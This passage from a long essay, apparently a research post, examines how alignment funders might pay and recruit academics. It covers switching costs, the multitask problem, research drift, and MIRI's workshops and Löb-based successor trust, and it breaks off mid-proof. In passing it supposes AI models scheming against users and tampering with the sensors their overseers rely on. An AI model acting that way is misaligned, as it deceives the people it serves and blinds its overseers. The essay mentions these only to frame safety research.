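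Myers also compared applicants with equally good proposals who won or lost because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the aims of the call. Both effects faded after four or five years, so the grants led to a few years of work on the subject but no lasting change in what these scientists studied.

Some of the measured cost may come from scientists' dislike of the subjects, not the difficulty of moving to them. NIH staff told Myers that they often use targeted calls to fund areas where the NIH had no active grants, and scientists may have avoided those areas for a reason. If so, the figures overstate the cost of switching subjects alone. But they are a better guide to the cost of getting scientists to work on a neglected problem, which is what an alignment organisation wants to know.

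### A grant is worth less than a salary

Myers's figures are amounts of research funding, which scientists can spend on staff and equipment but not on private expenses. The participation condition depends on how much that funding is worth to them personally.

*Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (Bertolotti, Myers and Tham, 2025) provides a rough way to convert research funding and administrative time into salary. It uses a survey that asked research-active professors in all major fields at about 150 American institutions how much salary they would give up for more funding or less administrative work. The median professor would give up 10 cents of salary for a dollar of funding, and $68 for one hour less of administration.

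At that rate, an extra $1 million a year in grants is worth about $100,000 a year in salary. This calculation is crude because it applies a median from all fields to biomedical scientists, who run expensive laboratories and may value funding more. It also relies on hypothetical choices, and nobody asked the professors what they would charge to change topic. But even if the true figure is several times higher, a small change of direction looks much cheaper in salary than in grants. The amount is also far below the $10 million that forum users wanted to offer Tao, although he would have had to make a much larger change.

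An organisation could also offer to relieve professors of administration. At $68 an hour, a professor who spends ten hours a week on it for 45 weeks of the year would value being rid of it at about $30,000, assuming each hour is worth the same. Colbourn's plan to pay universities for the absence of their staff might be useful for this reason.

Unconditional money has a weaker effect on what scientists study. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, asked professors how hypothetical grants of random size and length would change their research. The possible answers included taking more risks and pursuing projects less related to their current work. Realistic changes to a grant, of about 15–30%, moved the chance of choosing any given answer by only one or two percentage points. Larger grants made professors somewhat more inclined to expand their existing work, and smaller ones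 made them more inclined to explore.

The professors in the survey could spend the imaginary grant on any research they liked, and mostly would have continued their own, which counts against offering theorists unconditional sabbaticals. But a sabbatical among alignment researchers would also expose them to new arguments and colleagues, and the survey did not test the effect of that. Myers has also said he knows of no grant meant simply to let scientists change their laboratory's focus. Such a grant would fund the switch directly and would not require results while the scientist was still learning.

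### What happens to people who change subject

Changing subjects may also reduce the impact of a researcher's work. In *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology*, Hill, Yin and colleagues used millions of papers and patents to measure how far researchers had moved from their previous work. The further they moved, the less impact the new work had. The decline was steep and appeared in nearly every part of science.

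Researchers who know about the pivot penalty have good reason to demand more pay, although its cause is less certain than its existence. An anonymous referee, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praised the data but thought the study had neglected the benefits of changing direction. The referee also suggested other possible explanations for the penalty, including the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer.

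*Become a better you* (2021) reached nearly the opposite result. It compared scientists' later papers with their earlier ones and found that those who changed direction most gained most in citations. Both findings could be true, because a scientist's first paper in a new subject may do badly even if the tenth does well, and people who moved, failed and stopped publishing have no later papers to count. Some scientists also gain citations by moving into a fashionable field. For a one-year contract the first few papers matter most, so the penalty is the more relevant finding.

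Changing discipline puts people at a disadvantage even before they have an established career. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) examined applications to doctoral programmes and found that universities were less likely to admit people who wanted to change discipline. Those who got in were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work. Applicants at this stage have little reputation to damage, so part of the disadvantage must have other causes, such as missing training or a perceived lack of fit.

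A recommendation from someone who had published in the new discipline removed about three-quarters of the admissions penalty, though the evidence is only suggestive. If something similar holds later in a career, alignment organisations could make moving easier by finding respected people to vouch for newcomers. That would be much cheaper than compensating every newcomer for their new colleagues' suspicion.

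### When directing research is worth the extra pay

If scientists accept lower pay for control over their work, a funder has to decide when directing that work is worth the higher pay. Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008) modeled this choice in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*. In their model, an idea passes through a series of stages before it becomes valuable. Each stage can take place in a university, where scientists choose their own approach, or in a firm, where a manager can tell them what to do. Scientists dislike being directed, so the firm has to pay them more, but it gets more work on the approach it wants.

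A simplified version with invented numbers shows why the answer depends on the stage. The final result is worth $100 million, and a year spent on the funder's preferred approach has a 20% chance of completing a stage. Scientists who are free to choose take that approach half the time, so their chance of completing a stage in a given year is 10%. Scientists who are directed to use it always do, but they want an extra $100,000 a year.

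- In the last stage, direction adds ten percentage points to the chance of winning $100 million. That is worth $10 million, far more than the extra pay.
- One stage earlier, success only brings the project to the last stage, a position worth about $20 million. Direction is now worth $2 million.
- Two stages before the last, it is worth $400,000.
- Three stages before the last, it is worth $80,000, which is less than it costs.

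These numbers don't include wages in later stages, and including them would make directing scientists early on even less attractive. Aghion and colleagues conclude that academic freedom can be indispensable for early research, and that private firms become more attractive later, when they can direct scientists towards work with a higher payoff.

The model also explains why a company cannot simply promise the same freedom. Once a project looks valuable, the company will want to take control, and scientists who expect this will ask for more money at the start. A university can make the promise more credibly because it has little power to direct its professors. An alignment organisation that wants cheap early research might therefore do better to fund university posts than to hire the same people itself.

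If alignment will decide whether humanity survives, the final result is worth vastly more than $100 million, and the model implies that it is worth paying to direct scientists at every stage. But the model assumes that the funder knows which approach is promising. If nobody can tell good alignment work from bad, as Yudkowsky has argued, directed scientists may be no more likely to succeed than free ones, and the extra pay may buy nothing. A funder with a specific, well-understood problem has a much better case for paying people to work on it.

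### Mathematicians who took the money

Hedge funds are the most obvious evidence that money can get leading mathematicians to change what they work on. James Simons chaired the mathematics department at Stony Brook University and won the Veblen Prize, a major award in geometry, before leaving academia in 1978 to trade. His firm, Renaissance Technologies, became one of the most profitable hedge funds in history. His early colleagues included James Ax, a winner of the Cole Prize in number theory, and Elwyn Berlekamp, a Berkeley mathematician who rebuilt the firm's trading system and then returned to academia.

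These people moved far from their subjects. They also accepted secrecy, since a fund that published its methods would lose its advantage. So very high pay can compensate some excellent mathematicians for the difficulty of a large change of subject and the loss of publication, and the strong claim is not true of everyone at or near the top of the field.

It is harder to say whether the work bored them. Simons had traded before he left his university, and seems to have enjoyed it. Markets also give quick, clear feedback, which alignment research mostly lacks. Nobody recorded what these mathematicians thought of trading before the offers came, or how many others refused. Stern's method avoids part of this problem by looking at both accepted and rejected offers, but no such data exist for mathematicians and hedge funds.

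Recruiting is also easier for hedge funds. A fund that needs ten very good mathematicians can approach hundreds and hire the ten who would accept the least pay. Anyone trying to hire Tao has only one candidate, and he may require far more than the average. The hedge-fund evidence is therefore much stronger support for making offers to many strong mathematicians than for making one enormous offer.

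Laurent Lafforgue, who won the Fields Medal in 2002, left the Institut des Hautes Études Scientifiques near Paris in 2021 to join Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. He had already turned from the work that won him the medal to topos theory, an abstract theory that connects geometry and logic, and he continued with it at Huawei. The company hoped that the theory would prove useful in computing and communications. Because it chose a mathematician who was already interested in the subject it wanted studied, he stayed interested and had little need to change subject.

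Simons's earlier job falls between these cases. In the 1960s he broke codes for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that works for the US government. It let its mathematicians spend about half their time on their own research, which preserved much of the interest and career value of an academic post, and Simons produced important work in geometry there. An alignment organisation could offer the same arrangement, and a half-time contract might attract people who would refuse a full-time one at any salary it could afford.

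### How far the evidence from biology carries over

The most precise measurements come from the life sciences, where changing topic can involve equipment costs that mathematicians mostly avoid. Myers notes that a single piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000, and a biologist who changes topic may have to replace several. If equipment accounts for much of the fourfold figure, moving a mathematician an equal distance should cost less.

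The distance would not be equal, though. All the NIH's calls were for biomedical research, so Myers could observe a virologist moving to another virus but not to number theory. The data don't justify multiplying to conclude that two standard deviations cost sixteen times as much funding and three cost sixty-four. The cost might rise more slowly after the first step, since a researcher who has to learn a new field anyway may not mind which one it is.

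Age and position also limit the comparison. Stern's biologists were about 34 on average and looking for permanent jobs, so they had less to lose than a famous professor but also less security. Tenure could make some people more adventurous: in the survey by Myers and Tham, longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to pursue risky projects. A senior mathematician might therefore risk a year on alignment more readily than a postdoc, even though the mathematician's year costs more in salary.

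It is also unclear how attached mathematicians are to publishing. Stern warned that biologists with PhDs might be an extreme case, with an unusually strong taste for science. Pure mathematicians could easily be more extreme, because those who cared most about money have often left for finance or software. An organisation that recruits from mathematics departments is therefore mostly making offers to people who have already turned down better-paid work to stay in their subject.

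Machine-learning researchers resemble the people in these studies more closely. Many should have switching costs comparable to those of a biologist who responds to an NIH call close to their existing work, but they have far better alternatives, because AI companies offer them high salaries, large amounts of computing power and problems that many of them find exciting. An alignment organisation may have to spend most of its money matching what they could earn elsewhere, before it pays them anything extra to work on problems that don't interest them.

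## Why funded researchers drift towards easier or more familiar problems

A funder can pay enough to recruit a researcher and still not get the research it wanted. The researcher may take the money in good faith, work hard and publish well, but drift towards a problem that is easier or more familiar than the one the funder had in mind. This drift is one possible explanation for the rumour that Open Philanthropy once recruited able academics who then produced useless research.

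### The multitask problem

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied jobs that have several parts, only some of which an employer can measure. One of their examples is the proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests did not cover. Both predictions can be right. The multitask problem is that rewarding the measurable part of a job draws effort away from the rest.

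Papers are the academic equivalent of test scores. Suppose a researcher has 40 hours a week to divide between writing papers, which anyone can count, and a hard alignment problem on which nobody can measure progress. The researcher finds the hard problem interesting, but less so as the week goes on. The first hour on it is worth about $100 to them, and each later hour is worth $2.50 less than the one before. They neither like nor dislike writing papers, but papers bring some reward in pay and career prospects. They therefore work on the hard problem until another hour on it would be worth less to them than an hour on papers. If a paper takes 250 hours and the year has 50 working weeks, the result is as follows.

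| Reward for an hour on papers | Weekly hours on the hard problem | Weekly hours on papers | Papers a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| $25 | 30 | 10 | 2 |
| $50 | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| $75 | 10 | 30 | 6 |
| $100 | 0 | 40 | 8 |

A funder who sees only the list of publications will think the researcher in the bottom row is the most productive.

Researchers who are interested in the hard problem drift away from it more slowly. Suppose the first hour on it is worth $40 to a less interested researcher, and each further hour is worth $1 less. If the reward for working on papers is $25 an hour, the researcher will spend 15 hours on the hard problem, but if it is $50 an hour, they will spend none. So the people who needed the most money to join, because the problem did not interest them, are the most likely to leave it for something publishable.

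Holmstrom and Milgrom worked out when an employer should reward the measurable task at all, if it cannot measure the other one. The condition is

B₁ > B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

where B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more measurable work, B₂ is the value of a little more unmeasurable work, and the ratio C₁₂ / C₂₂ is how much unmeasurable work each extra unit of measurable work displaces. In the example above, an hour on papers displaces exactly one hour on the hard problem, so the ratio is 1. A bonus for papers makes sense only if the funder values an hour on papers more than an hour on the hard problem. Otherwise the formula gives a negative reward, which is a fine for publishing. Researchers could avoid the fine by leaving finished papers in a drawer, so in practice the best the funder can do is offer no reward for papers.

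The result is even simpler when the unmeasurable task is essential. Holmström and Milgrom imagine a homeowner hiring a builder, whose punctuality is easy to measure but whose attention to detail is not. If a careless job is worthless however quickly it is done, the homeowner should pay a fixed price with no bonus for speed. Holmström has since given similar but more general advice. According to MIT Sloan, he thinks high-risk industries do better with fixed salaries, while steadier jobs can have more performance measures.

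Alignment funders cannot easily follow this advice, because they control only part of the reward. A grant may pay a flat sum, but universities, journals and future employers will still reward papers. If those outside rewards are worth $50 an hour, a researcher on a flat grant is in the middle row of the table and spends half the week on papers.

A funder could instead hire the researcher full-time and limit their other work. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that employers should restrict outside activities most tightly when the main job is hard to measure. They cite evidence from electronics companies, where the best predictor of whether a company employed its own sales staff or used independent representatives was how hard it was to measure each person's sales. A funder could also split the job, giving one person the measurable tasks for performance pay and another the unmeasurable ones for a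 fixed salary.

This conflicts with the model of Aghion and colleagues, in which early research is better left to universities because scientists want higher pay if someone else directs their work. Which advice is better depends mostly on whether the funder knows more than the researcher about what to work on. Hiring someone also gives less control than it seems to. In the multitask model, employees on a fixed wage enjoy working up to a point and do as the employer asks because they don't mind how they divide their time, but researchers usually do mind. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said that he rarely gets to have anybody work on anything. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* quotes his explanation that researchers are "going to work on what they're going to work on".

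### Logic puzzles at the MIRI workshops

The best first-hand evidence of drift comes from the workshops where MIRI introduced outside mathematicians to its problems. According to notes by Jacob Steinhardt and Luke Muehlhauser, Muehlhauser said in January 2014 that MIRI was learning from the workshops that participants needed to ask how an AI would use their answer. People who saw only an interesting logic puzzle, or who had a mathematics journal in mind, chose different pieces of the problem. They could work all day on questions very close to the ones MIRI cared about and produce nothing of discernible value to it. People who were thinking explicitly about the application made by far the most new progress.

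Suppose a logician is funded to study how an AI should judge whether a mathematical statement is true when it has no time to prove it. The logician might instead prove an elegant theorem about a reasoner with unlimited time. The theorem would use the same vocabulary and might appear in a good journal, but it would not help a machine that has one second to decide.

Muehlhauser's account complicates the advice that mathematicians will work only on what interests them. The participants were interested enough to attend and apparently enjoyed the questions, but their interest was in the mathematics, not its purpose. Muehlhauser concluded that he still had to get people to care about safe AI and about these particular lines of research.

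His account is an impression, without counts or names. MIRI also judged progress by its own standards, which Steinhardt did not share. People who cared about the application may have contributed more because they spent more hours on the problems or talked more with MIRI's staff.

### Old work under a new name

The easiest way for researchers to accept alignment money is to change only how they describe their work. That takes a few days of writing, while changing subject might take years. Suppose a foundation announces $100 million for alignment and defines the problem loosely, because nobody agrees on exactly what it is. A professor who already studies how image classifiers cope with blurred pictures notices that the announcement mentions reliability. The professor writes an application in which every sentence is true, reviewers from the same specialism recommend it, and the research continues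 as before.

People who have to change least will therefore tend to apply first. Myers found this at the NIH, where most of the scientists who answered a targeted call already worked close to its subject. Many of the doctoral students Hobbhahn talked to also preferred to describe their existing topic in safety terms rather than change it.

How easily researchers can relabel their existing work depends on what the money is for. A commenter on *The role of academia in AI Safety*, an essay calling for more academic work on the problem, contrasted funding a specific project led by a named professor with endowing a professorship in the safety of very general AI. A funder can judge the project on its merits. The commenter suspected that a university would spend the endowment on whatever its professors would have done anyway and "shoehorn" the safety wording into press releases and CVs.

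Relabelling need not be dishonest, since some existing research does bear on alignment. For instance, methods for seeing how a neural network reaches its answers can help a company fix its product and help an overseer detect deception. But relabelling can change what people mean by "alignment". A student who enters the field through a relabelled laboratory will learn that alignment is whatever the laboratory does, and may later judge grant applications by that definition.

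Some funders use broad definitions on purpose, which makes it hard for outsiders to identify relabelling. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs a fund for AI safety research. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 awards totalling more than $5 million, including one for detecting biological threats and one for monitors that catch AI agents scheming against their users. Only the second is about alignment, but the fund had issued a call for biosecurity projects, so the first grantee was doing what the funder asked.

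### Publishing on the systems that exist

Even a researcher who sincerely changes subject has to publish. Reviewers in machine learning usually want experiments, and researchers can run experiments only on systems that already exist. So they replace a question about AI more capable than its overseers with one about a current model, and in the next paper they try to improve on the last paper's result.

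Another commenter in *The role of academia in AI Safety* thought this pressure was harmful because it leads academics to concentrate on what they can do with current systems, at the expense of more uncertain long-term work. In the commenter's view, it also leads them to choose subproblems they can finish quickly, without trying to understand the core difficulties.

A good example is eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI model to report what it knows even when its overseers cannot check the answer. To test a method, experimenters have to know whether the model's report was true, so they pick questions with known answers and hide those answers from the overseers. This is a reasonable way to begin, but a model can do well on such a test by learning to say what a well-informed person would say. That habit will fail on questions that no person can answer, which are the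 hard part of the problem and which the experiment leaves out.

Some testable versions of a problem keep more of its difficulty. *FAR.AI Grant Program* lists an award to Nicholas Tomlin of UC Berkeley for explaining the decisions of AI systems in domains such as chess and Go, where machines already play better than people. An overseer cannot judge unaided whether a surprising move is good, which is close to the situation alignment researchers worry about. But the rules of chess settle who won, and people will want AI to do many tasks that have no such rules.

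The essay itself defends the pressure to publish. It argues that papers force researchers to offer concrete solutions to concrete problems, and that they give the field the quick feedback it needs. It concedes that researchers would sometimes pursue the measure instead of the goal, but holds that this would still be better than a field that could measure little progress. In the multitask model, a researcher with no measurable task may spend 40 hours on the hard problem and achieve nothing, and nobody will know whether the work should stop.

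### Turning away from a difficulty

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks drift has already shaped most of the field. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he compares his colleagues to the drunk in the old joke who lost his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight because that is where the light is. He uses three imaginary newcomers to explain how this happens.

Alice and Bob finish computer science degrees and each get a short grant or a place on a training programme. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), learns why it is hard, sees that she is making no progress, and leaves to work on governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other so that a human can judge who is right. He gets some small results, feels that he is making progress, and continues. Funders keep paying him because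 they can see his results, while the effect of his work on humanity's survival is very hard to measure.

In this story, selection alone moves the field towards easier problems, without anyone changing their mind about what matters or relabelling anything. Suppose 100 people start on a hard problem and 100 on an easier one, and that each year 80% of the first group and 20% of the second give up or lose their funding. After two years, 4 people are left on the hard problem and 64 on the easier one. If those 68 then train the next generation, 94% of the teachers will work on the easier problem. Wentworth notes that this selection favours easy problems whether or not they are the right ones to work on, so we can't conclude from the model that Bob is wasting his time.

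Carol, the third newcomer, is also studying ELK, and she drifts within her own project. She notices that an AI system might tamper with the sensors its overseers rely on. In extreme cases the overseers could not detect that anything was wrong, so they could not learn from failures, check a solution, or get a reliable signal for training the system. She briefly wonders whether the problem could be solved without accurate sensor feedback at all. Wentworth considers this the moment when she first thinks about the core of ELK. But she sees nowhere to start, and within seconds she returns to something easier.

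Any justification comes after Carol has turned to the easier problem. She may introduce a simplifying assumption and say that the problem is impossible without it. She may say that the easier version is still useful, or that it will help to align near-term AI systems, which can then solve the harder version. Wentworth thinks that most often she does not consider whether her choice is justified, because the people around her treat her work as useful. If someone argues her out of one justification, he expects her to offer another soon.

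Wentworth blames recruitment. Many newcomers arrived through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and he thinks most of them lack the technical knowledge to see how to start on the hard problems. He would recruit people with roughly the ability and training of a physics postdoc into a community mostly separate from the existing field. He reports that physicists who grasp the hard parts usually see where to start immediately.

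This contradicts the view that outsiders with strong technical training are the ones who drift. Muehlhauser's logicians presumably had plenty of ability, but they still worked on the wrong thing by MIRI's standards. The two accounts can both be true if a researcher needs both the tools to make progress on the hard problem and a reason to choose it over a neater, related one.

Wentworth assumes that most of the field is avoiding the hard problems, and says he is speculating about what other researchers are thinking. One commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* called his comparison of ELK with debate massively overconfident. The commenter argued that nobody has proved that either approach must fail, and that people often conclude that trial and error will not work because they stopped at the first apparent obstacle. On this view, Alice gave up too early and Bob was right to continue.

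Another reply came from a physics doctoral student, the kind of recruit Wentworth wanted. The student wrote that AI would probably kill everyone, and offered to work as an underpaid assistant to someone with grand theoretical ambitions while learning the subject. They had no research ideas of their own yet, and the only route they knew into the field was a well-known training programme, which they feared would lead them to the work Wentworth was criticising. Interested and technically able people can still drift because the available jobs and mentors are all in other areas.

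### Why funders have trouble noticing

A funder could stop paying for work that has drifted, but drift is hard to recognise. Expert reviewers can check whether a proof is correct without knowing whether the theorem is relevant to real AI systems. Judging relevance requires understanding the whole problem, and the few people who do are usually busy doing research.

Small errors of judgement have a large effect when good proposals are rare. Suppose that 10 of 100 proposals address the core problem, and that a reviewer classifies each proposal correctly 70% of the time. The reviewer will approve 7 of the 10 good ones and 27 of the other 90, so only about a fifth of the approved projects will be on target. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time will approve 9 good proposals and 9 others, so half of the approved projects will still be off target.

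A shortage of this sort of expertise limits grant-making. *FAR.AI Grant Program* says that the program can currently consider only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record, because it has limited capacity to evaluate applications. Nomination saves time and probably keeps out the most obvious relabelling. But nominators can only suggest people they have heard of, and may favour approaches that resemble their own, so they could easily miss an unknown mathematician with a strange and valuable idea.

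Experts also disagree about who the experts are. In the discussion of *The role of academia in AI Safety*, the essay's author doubted that people working on alignment had any way to spot good researchers. One participant replied that interviews and trial tasks work acceptably when experienced alignment researchers run them, and that the main difficulty was a shortage of such researchers. The participant added that if these specialists were too confused to recognise talent, academics would be even more confused. That may be true, but it does not help a funder choose between specialists who think each other's work is useless.

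Good work may also look like drift for years. A commenter on Wentworth's essay pointed out that Darwin and Einstein went for years without publishable results on their main questions. Another added that if nobody can recognise good work until much later, it is hard to decide whom to fund and to persuade others to fund them. A patient funder will support some people who eventually do important work and many who are making no progress.

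Reviews of the field can reinforce the bias. Arb Research used money from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) to compile the 2025 review that quotes Altman. Arb tried to include early work that is hard to describe, but says it mostly failed and captured "legible work on legible problems", meaning things a researcher could already write a paper about. Anyone who uses such a review to see what the field is doing will see more of Bob's work than of Alice's.

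Some funders may not want to notice the drift. Wentworth imagines the head of an AI company who needs a safety strategy and consults two respected thinkers. One believes that alignment is very hard and incompatible with a race to build powerful AI. The other holds a view that can be stretched to allow the race to continue. The company adopts an even more convenient version of the second view. The drift happens when the funder chooses the question, so the research that follows will match what the funder asked for.

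### The case for academic research

Many people who know these arguments still think academics contribute a great deal to alignment, partly because academia is so large. Suppose 90,000 academics work on AI, 2% of their effort is relevant to alignment, and that effort is a fifth as useful as work by people who are deliberately trying to solve alignment. Together they would contribute as much as 360 dedicated researchers. Counting only researchers who use the word "alignment" would leave out all of this work.

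The conclusion depends heavily on how much less useful work is when it isn't aimed at the problem. If undirected work is one-fiftieth as useful as directed work, instead of one-fifth, the 360 becomes 36. Muehlhauser's experience suggests that the difference is large for theoretical questions, on which people near the topic contributed almost nothing. It is probably smaller for practical questions, such as how to make a model withstand deliberate attacks, because a solution can be useful whatever its inventor intended it for.

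People also disagree about what academia has achieved. In *The role of academia in AI Safety*, one participant argued that a disproportionate share of progress in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computations inside a neural network, had come from outside academia, through Chris Olah and his collaborators at OpenAI and Anthropic. Another replied that academics had made most of the important advances in interpretability as a whole, such as SHAP and LIME, two popular methods for explaining a model's outputs. Which example seems more relevant depends on what one thinks alignment requires. The first participant wanted to decide case by case where each project and person would do best, rather than abandon academia.

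Universities also have senior researchers who can supervise newcomers, and Rohin Shah thought alignment was short of mentors. A professor whose own research has drifted might therefore still be valuable for teaching students how to design an experiment or check a proof. The students could apply those skills to a problem closer to what the funder wanted, although they may well adopt the professor's taste in problems too.

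A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* argued that people are bad at predicting which work will matter, citing the history of AI. For a long time researchers looked down on simply making models larger, because it was not novel. Many academics disliked GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and almost nobody noticed an important paper on how performance improves with scale. In the commenter's view, research on interpreting current models could turn out as well as scaling did, or could be a dead end.

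Wentworth accepted part of this, saying that interpretability might plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have. But he proposed judging other work by whether it will still be relevant once researchers have solved the rest of the problem and much else has changed. He thinks it is normal for most research to be bad, but complained that in alignment the bad research is what spreads.

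Steinhardt and Muehlhauser had a similar disagreement in 2014. Steinhardt thought the best way to make progress on a very hard problem was to turn it into a series of problems of increasing difficulty, starting with today's systems. He acknowledged the risk that the easier problems would need an entirely different kind of work from the harder ones. Muehlhauser expected this to be common. Engineers can test a self-driving car, switch it off, adjust it and try again, but they may not be able to do that with an AI that improves itself beyond human ability. So whether easier work counts as drift depends on whether developers will be able to correct the first dangerous systems and try again.

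Researchers who drift may be moving to a better problem, which is an uncomfortable possibility for a funder. Both Steinhardt and Muehlhauser, the head of MIRI, had doubts about MIRI's work on decision theory. In the same conversation, Muehlhauser said that program synthesis, the automatic writing of software that meets a given specification, might be even more likely to be useful than decision theory, though he was unsure. If even he had doubts, a logician who ignored MIRI's questions may not have done much harm.

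Theorists can also go wrong when they have no contact with real systems. One commenter on Wentworth's essay argued that theoretical alignment work seems to have no reliable way of showing that it is heading towards something useful, and quoted the AI safety campaigner Connor Leahy on how bad people are at long chains of abstract reasoning without such contact. Another credited MIRI with important progress but thought it had suffered from being an echo chamber and from ignoring earlier research. Academics who pull the work back towards things they can test may be correcting the funder's mistake. As AI systems become more capable, research on current systems also gets closer to the original question.

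These arguments are strongest when the funder has only a vague idea of the problem. A funder with a precise question and a way to check the answer can tell when researchers have stopped working on that question, and has good reason to object. Most alignment funders have been between these two cases, which may be why they attach conditions to their grants but still leave researchers a lot of freedom.

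### What recent academic grants have produced

Funders have recently put much more money into academic alignment research, but so far they have mostly reported awards rather than results. The largest example is the Alignment Project, an international coalition led by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries (Griffin, 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*). The 60 successful projects cover mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science, and received an average of £450,000 each.

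These figures suggest that academics will apply for alignment money. They do not show how many applicants changed subject, and when fewer than one in thirteen succeed, all applicants have a strong reason to describe their work in the funder's terms. The winners include established academics. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, announced that two of its fellows, Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang, were among four Canadian researchers with projects in the programme. Both already held prestigious research chairs in AI, so they probably had their own research agendas before they received the funding.

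CIFAR's *A year of impact for AI safety in Canada* (2026), which reports results from Canada's academic safety programme, highlights safeguards for vulnerable users of companion chatbots and a study of how reliable and accurate 11 leading AI models are. Both concern current systems, as the theory of publication pressure would predict. This is consistent with drift but not good evidence of it, because the government may well have wanted work on current systems, and one year is too short for most theoretical work to produce anything.

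AISI's *The Alignment Project* page says that applications are closed and that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though AISI expects to offer other academic grants. The first round could still provide the missing evidence. It had more than 700 unsuccessful applicants, so by about 2030 its funders could compare them with the successful ones, as Myers did with NIH applicants.

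## Rewriting alignment problems so that mathematicians and computer scientists want them

A funder that cannot afford a reluctant researcher can try changing the problem to suit the researcher's interests. In the invented example above, a professor with no interest in alignment would need $480,000 for a year's contract. If someone restates the alignment problem as a question in the professor's own subject, the professor may enjoy it as much as their usual work and be able to publish the answer in the usual journals. They would then lose nothing by switching, so the required pay would fall to $200,000, their present salary.

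Alignment organisations have been trying to restate their problems in ways that appeal to mathematicians and computer scientists since 2012. This is hard to do well because whoever restates a problem has to decide what to leave out, and a mathematician drawn by the mathematics may not notice if the important part is missing.

### MIRI's workshops and its 2014 agenda

For most of its history MIRI had worked on strategy, community-building and rationality training. Other groups were taking over those jobs, and at the beginning of 2013 MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser, decided to concentrate on technical research. He said in a strategy discussion recorded by Open Philanthropy that nobody else seemed likely to make the technical progress, and that he expected to learn some things about strategy only by trying to design safe systems. He also thought technical questions attracted extremely intelligent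 people more easily than strategy did, and that academics took them more seriously.

Muehlhauser hoped these people would then think about strategy too. Some of the workshop participants were joining a reading group he was starting on the draft of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of advanced AI, so the mathematics was partly a way to meet people. Jacob Steinhardt, who took part in the discussion, thought this plan was oversimplified because people have different skills, and he was not sure that mathematicians had the best ones for the job.

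The first workshop, in November 2012, was very small. It led to a paper by Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff, Mihály Bárász and Paul Christiano, who was then a doctoral student in theoretical computer science. Later workshops drew more academics. John Baez, a mathematical physicist, came to one in December 2013. Will Sawin, then a graduate student and now a prominent number theorist, worked with Abram Demski on the limits of computer programs that assign probabilities to mathematical statements. Baez and Sawin continued with their own subjects, but a few others stayed, including Benja Fallenstein, who joined MIRI's staff.

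In 2014 MIRI set out its first agenda for technical work, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. Nate Soares (2018), who by then ran MIRI, described the agenda's main subject as reasoning systems that are smaller than their environment, have no sharp boundary with it, and must reason about themselves. Standard decision theory, by contrast, assumes that an agent is outside the world it acts on, like a chess player outside the board.

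The agenda's best-known result is logical induction, a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved yet. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) explains it as a market in which each statement is a stock. Traders buy and sell while a slow process proves theorems. The prices are good enough to serve as probabilities if no trader who computes reasonably fast and risks a limited sum can make unlimited profits. This turns the vague question of how confident to be in an unproved statement into a precise question about whether traders can beat a market.

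Outside opinion of this work was mixed. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had experts review some of MIRI's papers, and concluded that the output resembled what a bright graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. One reviewer complained that a paper on assigning probabilities to statements ignored how much computation this would take, although limited computation was the reason for studying the question. MIRI's defenders replied that the reviewers had undervalued stating problems precisely, which can make them easy to solve. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million, largely because another expert thought highly of logical induction.

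The agenda was less successful as a recruiting tool. Soares wrote that MIRI had previously known how to speed up its research only with "a (relatively atypical) breed of mathematician", and had needed people whose research taste closely matched its own. The workshops helped MIRI find a few such people, but most mathematicians who enjoyed the puzzles were not among them.

### Trusting a successor: a problem translated into logic

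One of MIRI's problems shows what a translation can gain and lose. Suppose an AI system can design its own replacement. Before switching the replacement on, the system should make sure the replacement will pursue the same goal. The system cannot check every future action in advance, because the replacement will be more capable and will think of actions the original never considered.

MIRI's version makes this precise. An agent takes an action only if it can prove that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms. The natural argument for trusting the successor has two steps:

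- The successor will only do what it has proved to be safe.
- Whatever it has proved to be safe really is safe.

The first step is true by design, but the agent gets stuck on the second. Let PA stand for Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and let □φ be the sentence "there is a proof of φ in PA". PA can express such sentences because a proof can be coded as a number. Löb's theorem is then:

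for any sentence φ, if PA proves (□φ → φ), then PA proves φ.

Let φ be the sentence "this action is safe", and let □φ mean that PA proves φ. To trust its successor, the agent needs PA to prove □φ → φ for every action the successor might take. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove this only for actions it can already prove safe, and for those the agent doesn't need the successor's judgement. If PA proved the implication for every sentence, including "0 = 1", it would prove that 0 = 1.

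The proof of the theorem is short:

1. Gödel's method of self-reference gives a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if PA proves ψ, then φ".
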